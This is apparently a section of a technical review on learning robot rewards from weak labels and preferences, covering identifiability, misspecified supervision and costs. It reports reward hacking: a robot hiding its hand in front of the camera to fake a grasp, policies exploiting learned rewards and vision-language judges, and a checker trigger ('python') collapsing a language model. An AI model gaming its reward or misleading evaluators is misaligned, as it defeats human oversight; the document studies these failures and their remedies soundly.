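Suppose one team photographs the door at angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Another team takes 80% of its photographs between 0 and 30 degrees and the rest between 30 and 90, spread evenly within each range.

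| Door angle | Coordinate with even coverage | Coordinate with 80% of images below 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | −0.97 | −0.25 |
| 30° | −0.43 | 0.84 |
| 60° | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Both teams' encoders are consistent with every rank label, but they give different rewards for the same door angle. Suppose the goal is a door open at 30 degrees. With the first team's encoder, the reward is −0.29 at 15 degrees and −0.74 at 60. With the second team's encoder, it is −1.20 at 15 degrees and −0.19 at 60, so the robot gets a higher reward for overshooting by 30 degrees than for stopping 15 degrees short.

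With two factors, suppose the robot can leave a block either 3 cm to the left of its target or 4 cm behind it. If both coordinates are in centimetres, the rewards are −9 and −16, so the robot leaves the block to the left. If the left-right coordinate is doubled, perhaps because the photographs are closely spaced in that direction, the rewards become −36 and −16, and the robot leaves the block behind the target instead.

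The distortion was probably mild in Lee and colleagues' simulations, because the program mostly sampled factor values evenly. With evenly spread values, even a perfect encoder of this kind would have a correlation of only 0.977 with the true factor. The best correlations in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* are about 0.98, which should be the most this method can reach. Photographs from a real robot would often cover the range less evenly.

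Other kinds of pairs can reveal the spacing between values. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) considers pairs that are more likely to occur when their factor values are close, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. A network trained to recognise such pairs can recover the factors up to an affine map. For a single factor, this map changes only the unit and the zero point, so equal steps stay equal. With several factors, the map can mix them unless the distance has a more specific form. For a single property like door angle, it might be simpler to measure the angle in a few images and fit a curve that converts the coordinate to degrees.

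### Correlated factors and ties

The guarantee for rank pairs assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. Weakly-supervised control draws its latents independently, so if each latent controls only its own factor, the generator cannot match data in which two labelled factors are correlated. For example, when a robot lifts a block, the block and the gripper are high together, so the generator must either generate impossible scenes or let one latent influence both heights.

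In principle, labelling fewer factors can help here. If only the block's height is labelled, the gripper's height may depend on both latents, and the generator can then reproduce the correlation without breaking the block's consistency.

No generator can separate two factors that are perfectly correlated in the data. If the gripper holds the block in every image, "Which block is higher?" and "Which gripper is higher?" have the same answer for every pair of images. The encoder could learn either height, and the difference would appear only when the robot dropped the block. Shu and colleagues' assumptions exclude such cases. Their rule for overlapping groups requires a path between any two possible scenes that changes one group of factors at a time and never passes through an impossible scene. They also assume that the image shows every factor, which is false when the arm hides a block.

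Ties also violate the assumptions. In Lee and colleagues' lifting tasks, the program placed the object on the table with probability 0.8, so both objects are on the table in 64% of random pairs. The label is 1 if the first object is lower and 0 otherwise, so these ties are all labeled 0. As a result, about 82% of real labels are 0, compared with half of the generated ones. The discriminator can rely on this difference without using the images.

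Most of these labels also contain little information about height. Only 4% of pairs, or about 41 of 1,024, compare two lifted objects, which helps explain why the encoder learned height poorly. Letting annotators answer "the same" would at least avoid the misleading zeros, and collecting more images of lifted objects would supply the missing comparisons.

### What preferences determine about a reward

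Trajectory preferences show which behaviour is better, but many reward functions can explain the same preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function could not be detected even with unlimited data.

One such change is potential-based shaping. Suppose the potential φ is 5 when the door is ajar and 0 when it is closed or fully open. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, shaping adds the change in φ to each step's reward.

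| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to ajar | 0 | 5 |
| Ajar to open | 1 | −4 |
| Whole attempt | 1 | 1 |

The added terms cancel over a whole attempt, apart from the potential of the starting state. If that potential is the same for every starting state, comparing whole attempts cannot distinguish the two rewards. Comparing clips can distinguish them, because the second step scores higher under the original reward and the first scores higher under the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare clips of every kind and length, and choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, their answers determine the reward of every possible step.

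In practice, the clips being compared usually have equal lengths, so adding 2 to the reward of every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves preferences unchanged. But it can change the best policy if an attempt ends when the robot succeeds. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and finishing adds 10. A robot that finishes in 5 steps gets a total of 5, and one that takes 20 steps gets −10. With 2 added to each step, the totals become 15 and 30, so the robot gets more reward by delaying success.

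*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses this ambiguity in models that sum rewards over a clip. Certain pairs of clips help to resolve it, and their absence may explain why such models often failed to learn a good reward from two of the paper's datasets. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero, which sets the constant by convention rather than from people's answers.

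### Why some disagreement is informative

Annotators who sometimes choose the worse clip can reveal more than annotators who never do. In the formulas of *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), if annotators never err, a choice of clip B over clip A gives only the inequality R(A) ≤ R(B), where R is a clip's score, whereas a known probability of choosing B gives an equation for the difference between the two scores.

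How much people prefer one outcome to another matters when the robot's actions have uncertain results. Suppose people always prefer a plate set down quickly to one set down slowly, and either to a broken plate. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do scores of 3, 2 and 0. If moving fast breaks the plate half the time, its average score is 1.5 in both cases. If moving slowly never breaks the plate, the robot should move fast under the first set of scores and slowly under the second. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they studied determine enough of the reward to compute the best policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons do not.

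One remedy is to ask people about risks: "Would you prefer a slow placement, or an even chance of a fast one and a broken plate?" Error-free answers to all such questions determine the reward except for shaping, a positive scale factor and the rewards of steps that the robot can never reach. None of these affects the best policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the same principle to score how well a reward agrees with people's preferences. The score stays the same when an engineer shapes the reward or multiplies it by a positive number.

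How often people disagree about which of two outcomes is better can indicate the size of the difference only if people make errors the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. This inference also works worst for the most serious failures. Nearly everyone prefers an intact plate to a broken one, so their answers contain almost no information about how much worse the broken plate is.

### When the reward only needs to produce the right policy

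A robot can behave perfectly with the wrong reward, because the best policy stays the same under any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best in every state, such as a larger penalty for an action that was already a mistake. The table compares several changes to the reward, assuming unlimited data, a fixed environment and, where choice probabilities are known, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

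| Change to the reward | Do choice probabilities between whole attempts reveal it? | Does the order of whole attempts reveal it? | Does the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, with the same potential at every start | No | No | No |
| Multiplying every reward by 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Changing rewards for steps the robot can never reach | No | No | No |
| Stretching the gaps between attempts without changing their order | Yes | No | Possibly, if results are uncertain |

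Skalse and colleagues point out that training often fails to find the best policy. The reward must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly.

Moving the robot to a new environment is harder still. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it half the time. The push has an average reward of 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for opening and 0 for sticking or the reverse. Demonstrations cannot distinguish these two rewards if the demonstrator's choices depend only on averages. On a door that always opens, though, the push gets 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Trajectory preferences have an advantage because annotators see whether the door opened. But even perfect preferences don't determine the reward for events that are possible only in the new environment.

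### Hidden objectives

An overall preference may combine several objectives, which raises the question of whether they can be recovered separately afterwards. Drago and colleagues answer this question for their model, which allows four responses, including "incomparable" to signal a conflict. The model's probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the differences between two runs.

The answers therefore determine the sum of the objectives, but not each objective. If there are two objectives, such as speed and care, the answers don't determine which is which. They also don't determine how large the conflicts are, because an annotator who is very sensitive to small conflicts can give the same answers as a less sensitive one who sees large conflicts.

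With three or more objectives, infinitely many solutions fit the same answers. For example, run A might beat run B by 2 on speed and lose by 1 on both care and quietness. The answers would be the same if A won by about 1.73 on speed, lost by about 1.73 on care and tied on quietness, as long as the same rotation changed the differences for every other pair of runs. In both cases, the differences add up to 0 and their squares add up to 6.

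A policy that is best for the unweighted sum of the learned objectives is also best for the unweighted sum of the true ones. The guarantees weaken when a user wants unequal weights and there are three or more objectives. Freeform Preference Learning asks about speed and care by name, which avoids having to work out which learned objective is which. Even the four-answer model must be given the number of objectives.

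### Information that needs a different question

In weakly-supervised control, the target value comes from the goal image and the choice of relevant properties comes from the user's list. Rank pairs supply neither. Preferences can help show which properties matter, but only if the properties vary separately. If every gentle run in the recordings is also slow, a preference for those runs could equally reflect a liking for gentleness or for slowness. A gentle but fast run would distinguish the two.

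Labels show how a person weighs one goal against another only when each run in a pair is better in a different respect. Suppose run A takes 30 seconds and drops a plate 5 cm, while run B takes 90 seconds and doesn't drop it. If the harm grows in proportion to the height, a person who chooses B considers avoiding each centimetre worth at least 12 seconds. If the same person then accepts a 2 cm drop to save 60 seconds, avoiding a centimetre is worth at most 30 seconds to them.

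Limits on how the robot does the task also require separate questions. An annotator who always prefers the run with less force on the hinge has not indicated that the hinge breaks at a certain force. Asking whether each run was acceptable would help locate that limit. The comparisons also cover only the behaviour that annotators see. Two photographs of a set table do not show whether the robot reached across a lit stove, so an annotator can object to that only after seeing the whole run or being asked about the robot's path.

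## How misspecified labels mislead the robot

Supervision is misspecified when the labels, or the choice of what to label, describe something other than the intended task. Training a robot on such supervision can lead to reward hacking. The labels may leave out a property that matters, or the reward model may learn the wrong cue from correct labels. The camera view may mislead the annotator, or an automatic judge may report success too early. The harm an error does depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and repeat it.

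### Leaving out a property that matters

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* warns of two mistakes in choosing factors of variation. If the user ignores some factors, the robot may take longer to learn certain tasks. If the user adds spurious ones, the robot may be "blinded" to parts of the world and perform worse. Lee and colleagues consider the second mistake the bigger problem.

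Suppose a robot has to push a full cup to a mark on the table, and the user labels only the cup's position as relevant. The goal photograph shows the cup standing upright on the mark, but the program keeps only the two position coordinates. The robot can push the cup there carefully in 40 steps, or knock it over and roll it there in 10. The reward at each step is the negative squared distance to the mark. If the cup starts 2 units away and moves at a steady speed, the rewards add up to about −51 for the careful push and −11 for the roll, so training favours knocking the cup over.

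The warning that ignoring a factor slows learning applies only to factors that are a means to the goal, such as the position of the robot's hand. Even if the labels leave that out, the hand still has to reach the cup for the attempt to succeed. The cup being upright is part of the goal itself, so when the labels ignore it, the robot quickly learns the wrong behaviour, and more practice only makes it better at that.

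The warning about spurious factors does not cover the cup either, because nobody has added a spurious factor. The policy receives an encoding of the whole image, which may well show that the cup is lying down, but the reward does not penalize the fall.

Omitting a relevant factor can also be harder to notice than adding an irrelevant one. If the user lists the direction of the cup's handle, which is irrelevant, the robot might leave the cup 0.5 units short with the handle correct (a reward of −0.25) instead of placing it exactly with the handle 1 unit off (−1). Anyone who measures the cup's position will notice that error. The fallen cup scores perfectly on that measure, because weakly-supervised control evaluates the robot on the same factors that it uses for the reward. Somebody has to watch the finished attempts to see what is wrong.

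Labelling the cup's tilt and adding it to the list fixes this, but only if the labelled images include tipped cups. Otherwise, annotators have no difference in tilt to compare.

A robot can learn the wrong behavior when its reward model lacks information that the labels depend on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on preferences between simulated attempts to feed a person with a spoon. The preferences depended partly on what happened to the food. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts. With the food included, it succeeded in 97%.

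A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it also could not observe the food. The drop in success therefore came from the reward model's missing information, not the policy's. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because another reward model with full information reached only 60% on the same task in the main experiment.

### Learning the wrong cue from correct labels

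A reward model can also fail even when it has all the relevant information and every label is correct. If two properties always occur together in the training pairs, either one explains the labels. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure reward confusion. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a property that accompanies the right answer without determining it.

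In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues trained each reward model on 52,326 correctly labelled pairs, which were all the possible pairs from 324 simulated attempts. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Simulated task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
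| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. Suppose the true reward is the negative distance to the mouth in centimetres, so a spoon 20 cm in front gets −20 and a spoon at the mouth gets 0. A reward model that measures how far back the spoon is relative to the mouth gives the same two scores, but it gives +10 to a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, where the true reward is −10.

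The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved so fast that its reward for speed outweighed its distance from the target.

The learned reward for the reaching task gave the spinning policy a score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. Scoring a known good policy with the reward model is therefore a useful test. If a new policy scores far higher than the good one, someone should check what the new policy is doing.

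None of the obvious repairs worked on every task. Adding labels raised feeding success from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but left scratching success at about 1% or below. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Scratching improved sharply once the researchers added an input directly indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch.

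Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty as well and did even worse. The problem is milder for simple tasks. For a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger sets of labels produced a roughly correct reward.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked colour to the correct cube. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour during training on a given task. When the researchers then swapped the colours, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model using camera images fell from 83% to 17% for picking up the cube and from 100% to 5% for pulling it. Guessing would give 50%, so these models had learned to rank the attempts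 by colour. In two pushing tasks, the researchers linked the background colour to success and then reversed the link, and accuracy fell to 23% and 11%.

Their remedy, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to the preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and the reward network converts the attempt into a list φ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

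φ = φ_reason + φ_rest, where φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ

The reward is the sum of two scores, one from φ_reason and one from φ_rest. Training requires the φ_reason score to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the φ_rest score to be equal for both attempts. If size lies along ψ and colour does not, colour can no longer explain why one attempt was better.

With reasons, the better version reached 79% and 90% accuracy on the reversed backgrounds. In the cube tasks, part of the improvement came from variety alone. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. Training one ordinary model on all four raised accuracy with swapped colours from 17% to 53% for picking and from 5% to 59% for pulling. Adding reasons raised these figures to 96% and 98%. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the pairs had them.

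A program wrote all these labels and reasons, so the reasons were always true. People may leave out what actually influenced their labels, and Hwang and colleagues have not tested the method on a real robot. The simplest precaution, which doesn't require reasons, is to collect some pairs in which relying on the suspected cue would give the wrong label, and check the reward model's accuracy on those pairs separately.

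### Views that mislead the annotator

A label based on a picture describes what the picture shows, which may differ from what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

A robot can learn to mislead people without any intention to deceive. A single camera shows everything along one line of sight at the same point in the image, so a hand well in front of an object can appear to be touching it. Some early attempts probably ended with the hand in such a position by chance, and people judged them better than attempts that looked like misses. The reward model learned to score this view highly, and the policy learned to produce it.

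More annotators would not have helped, because they would all have made the same error. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which fixed this case. A second camera or a sensor in the gripper would be a more general check. An annotator can also ask for a test that a grasp that only looks real would fail, such as lifting the object.

### False successes from a vision-language model

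Vision-language models can make a similar mistake without any unusual camera angle. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, using only rewards from Qwen3-VL, which classified the task as complete or incomplete at every step. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero.

The model's outputs on recordings of successful attempts help explain this. It labeled 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg as successful, but only 0.6% of those that ended after. A robot could therefore collect more reward from an unfinished task than from a finished one.

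The repair, called Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the question and leaves the model itself alone:

1. Record a few demonstrations (three for the simulated tasks) and mark the frames in which the task is complete.
2. Cut each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive frames.
3. Show a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five of its mistakes, and ask for a better instruction.
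4. Score the new instruction on all the clips, and keep it if it beats the old one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 rounds, then use the final instruction throughout the robot's training.

The score in step 4 is

score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

False positives count 100 times as much as misses. An instruction that accepts every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00. An instruction that always produces "no" also scores 1.00, even though the robot would never receive a reward. Searches that reached such an instruction rarely led to a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches from different starting points and used the best result.

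| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted: before, after | Finished clips accepted: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a can | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

The zeros are optimistic because they come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction. The clips also contain no failed attempts, only unfinished parts of successful ones, so they do not test how the model would judge a nut that the robot dropped beside the peg.

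Training robots with the tuned instructions is a better test. Here the model gave one reward at the end of each attempt. On four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, including the nut and the stick, the tuned instructions raised success rates by up to 40%, and their rewards outperformed every other reward based on a vision-language model, including RoboReward. On one of these tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the robot did almost as well as with the true reward. The tuned instructions also led to better policies for the can and the square nut.

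A real Franka arm had to put a lid on a pot, starting with the lid in its gripper. The researchers tuned the instruction on ten demonstrations. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that of a robot trained on a hand-written success test.

Some of the tuned instructions rely on questionable cues. One describes a blue stick as red. Another, for closing a box, counts the task as complete only if the closed box is also off the table, which the original task did not require. Such cues can work as long as the scene looks like the demonstrations, but Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could fail if visual conditions change.

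A stricter threshold is a simpler way to reduce false positives. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Qwen3-VL model, trained on labelled real attempts, to pick out successes from artificial videos of a robot at work, which the policy then imitates. When the researchers asked the model for a plain yes or no on 40 hand-labelled trajectories, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures. They therefore accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives.

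After two rounds, the robot's average success rate on five real tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a robot that imitated only its own real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution to this result is unknown. The threshold suits their method because they generate 500 videos per task in each round, enough that they can discard some good ones. But it removes only the errors that the model makes with low confidence, so a convincing false grasp could still pass.

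### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 1% of a robot's early attempts succeed and 0.1% end in a trick that only looks like success. An automatic judge accepts 70% of the real successes, every instance of the trick and no other failures, so its accuracy is 99.6%. After each round, the policy learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the proportions in which they occurred.

| Round | Real successes | Trick | Attempts that earn a reward |
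|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 7 | 45% | 55% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 99.8% |

The reward rises in every round, while true success rises at first and then collapses. The trick displaces real success because the judge rewards the trick every time but rewards a real success only 70% of the time. If the judge also accepted every real success, the trick would stay about a tenth as common as real success. A stricter judge that misses many successes can therefore make the robot more likely to use any trick the judge still accepts.

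Suppose instead that the judge makes the same number of false positives at random, accepting any failure with probability 0.1%. Its accuracy is still 99.6%. After one round, about 12% of attempts are failures, much as before. But repeating an accepted failure earns a reward only one time in a thousand, so failures fall to about 0.02% after the second round. Held-out accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which judge will train a good robot and which a useless one.

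*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut a model's accuracy from 86% to 0.6%. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. These studies did not involve robots, which cannot produce a trigger as easily as a language model can write a word.

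The Demo2Reward results fit the same pattern. A judge can be scored by the share of finished clips it accepts minus the share of unfinished clips it accepts. The new instruction lowered this score from 74 to 69 percentage points for the can and from 32 to 7 for the square nut. Both judges got worse by this measure, but both robots learned better, apparently because removing the false positives mattered more than the additional misses.

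Another weakness of held-out labels is that they usually come from the same recordings as the training labels, while the policy produces new behaviour. Tien and colleagues measured how far a small and a large reward network were from the true reward. The large network was slightly closer on the training states (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but farther away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60).

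### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Omitted property | Wrong cue | Misleading view | False success from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label new behaviour during training | Helps if people judge the whole result | Helps | Does not help without a better view | Helps |
| Check true outcomes | Reveals it if the check includes the property | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Keep axes separate | Helps if someone names the property | Helps a little | Does not help | Does not help |
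| Use labels only to explore | Does not help if the goal omits it too | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Something else must detect success |

Labelling new behaviour works because the policy exposes the reward model's mistakes. Once the robot moves a spoon behind someone's head, an annotator can mark that attempt as worse, which gives the reward model the example it lacked. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels during training for this reason.

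*VLAW* provides evidence from real robots, but for a different kind of model, a network that generates videos of what the robot's actions will lead to. After training on expert demonstrations, the network wrongly predicted success for 11 of 20 real failures. This fell to 1 of 20 when Guo and colleagues added the robot's own attempts to the training data. But new labels do not help if annotators keep seeing the same misleading view, as with the false grasp.

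Checking the true outcomes of a small sample of attempts can be enough to reveal all four kinds of failure. If a tenth of rewarded attempts are false successes, checking 30 rewarded attempts at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. The sample has to come from recent attempts, because false successes may have been too rare to find earlier in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

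A hand-written success check can still be misspecified. In the pot experiment, the check measured only whether the robot's hand was within 2.5 cm horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically of a target position. A robot that dropped the lid on the way could pass, even though looking at the pot would show that it had failed.

Scoring on separate axes, as in Freeform Preference Learning, makes some failures easier to see. A fallen cup could score high for position and low for staying upright, whereas the fall might not show in a single score. But someone has to think of the second axis, and the model can still learn either score from the wrong cue.

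HuGE uses labels only to guide exploration, which limits the damage from wrong comparisons as long as a correct description of the goal comes from another source. If that description specifies only the cup's position, a cup lying on its side in the right place still counts as success.

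## How the cost compares with written rewards and demonstrations

Weak labels take little human time per answer. In HuGE's crowd trial, 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average, or less than four seconds each. At that rate, all 2,678 labels took no more than about three hours. A demonstration takes minutes, and a written reward needs an expert, who often gets it wrong. But the label count leaves out the expert work around the labels. No published experiment appears to give all these methods the same number of human hours on the same robot task.

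| Way to specify the task | Who does the work | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | An expert who knows the task and the learning algorithm | A new formula and new rounds of tuning |
| Reward code from a language model | The model, after a person supplies a simulator and usually a measure of success | A new description, measure of success and search |
| Demonstrations | Someone who operates the robot | New demonstrations, perhaps fewer if the tasks share a skill |
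| Weak labels | Mostly untrained people, after an expert sets up the questions | A new goal image for rank pairs, but new answers for most other labels |

### How often experts write faulty rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training with it, watching the result and changing the reward.

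The researchers then gave 30 people with training in the field, most of them PhD students, an hour to solve a toy problem. A simulated agent on a small grid has to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings.

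Even so, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave +0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. This participant, like 83% of the group, had ranked the four states by how good they seemed. But rewards add up over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step may outweigh the reward for the goal.

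A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants added hints about how to reach that state. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people tuning a reward for a simulated moon lander also chose a dense reward.

A reward that works with one algorithm may not work with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the toy problem by how well an agent learned from them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. An engineer who switches algorithms may have to tune the reward again, whereas stored labels remain valid.

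Published rewards have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, examines 19 papers on self-driving cars. The researchers had enough detail on nine of the rewards to compare the totals for a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

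These studies used a grid world and cars rather than robot arms, and they don't measure how many hours it takes to write a good robot reward. They suggest that an hour of expert time is often too little to set even four numbers in a reward well, whereas the humanoid reward for opening doors had 33 terms.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 as follows:

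1. A person supplies the simulator's code, a description of the task and a function that scores finished policies.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
3. The program trains a policy with each one and scores it.
4. The model receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.
5. The search runs for five rounds, and the whole procedure is repeated five times.

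The paper reports that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' own on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). That count seems to include ties, since the breakdown lists Eureka as better than or level with the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Eureka also produced a reward that trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which hand-written rewards had not achieved.

The search saves expert time by using far more computation. Five repetitions of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, produce 400 rewards per task. If each candidate needed the 20 hours that HuGE's real robot took to learn to pick up and place an object, a single repetition of 80 candidates would take one robot 67 days. Such searches therefore run in simulation. Some of the training is also wasted. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) gives examples of Eureka candidates that are worded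 differently but compute the same thing. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra in a much smaller search, with two rounds of two candidates, but each candidate still trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

A person still has to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's feedback depends on an existing scoring function. Such a function is easy to write in simulation, but on a real robot it again requires a way to measure the door's angle. *RDA* (2026) replaces the scoring function with a vision-language model that judges images of the robot's attempts, but the model's errors can make the feedback wrong.

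*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods with equal amounts of policy training. RDA was the only one that never used the benchmark's score, and its results were less consistent on tasks such as bathing a patient, where images may not show whether the robot has succeeded. The paper also tested 30 refinements, of which only four clearly helped. A version of RDA that combined a few simple refinements ranked second overall, still without using the score.

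High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched the trained policies and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoid ones. One high-scoring policy for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The humanoid benchmark's reward for walking gave high scores to hopping backwards. Someone still has to watch the robot, because better search cannot fix a faulty measure of success.

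Ma and colleagues also let a person replace the score with written comments, so the person only had to describe what looked wrong and the language model wrote the reward formula. The resulting simulated humanoid ran somewhat more slowly than the one Eureka had trained for speed, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### What demonstrations cost

In *RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu et al., 2018), remote workers controlled a simulated arm by moving an iPhone while watching the arm in a web browser. In 137.5 hours, they produced over 2,200 successful demonstrations of two tasks, sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs, which is about 3.75 minutes per success.

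The time a demonstration takes depends on the controller. In a test with eight students, sorting objects took an average of 90 seconds with a phone, 79 with a virtual-reality controller, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual-reality controller was not statistically significant, which suggests that a phone, which most people already own, is good enough.

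The collection took only 22 hours of system time because about six people worked at once, each with a separate simulated arm. On real hardware, each extra person demonstrating at the same time needs another robot. Comparisons don't have this limit, since any number of people can judge recordings from a single robot.

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a real two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors use it to pick up sweets. The 231 volunteers recorded 817 sessions but spent 36% of their time playing freely instead of doing the tasks. The researchers then rated the quality of every moment of the recordings by hand and collected 400 expert demonstrations of their own.

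| Task | Expert demonstrations only | Mixed with the crowd's | Mixed, then expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 38% | 28% | 43% |
| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, second scene | 20% | 13% | 40% |
| Dispense jelly beans into a cup | 49 | 9 | 20 |
| Open a bag, take a sweet and close it | 5 | 17 | 22 |

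The last two rows are scores out of 100 for partial completion. Adding the crowd's recordings made the policy worse on four of the six tasks, probably because it copied their fumbling. Training on everything first and then on expert demonstrations alone helped on four tasks. The crowd's recordings also raised success on a new task, unzipping a bag of tools, from 60% to 80% with the same 50 expert demonstrations. Untrained people can therefore contribute useful demonstrations, but in this project they did not replace the experts' demonstrations.

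### What three hours of human time buys

Some comparisons take longer than four seconds. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot moving a can, which took 15.4 minutes on average, or 26 seconds per pair. Participants overlooked details and expected to tire if they had to label more pairs. Some changed their criteria along the way. One first counted knocking the can over as a serious fault, then saw that the robot could still pick it up. An interface that highlighted unusual moments made a second group's answers more consistent but slower.

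The table converts these rates into what people could produce in three hours.

| Kind of work | Measured rate | Output in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two states | At most 4 seconds | At least 2,700 answers |
| Comparing two videos of a whole attempt | 26 seconds | About 420 answers |
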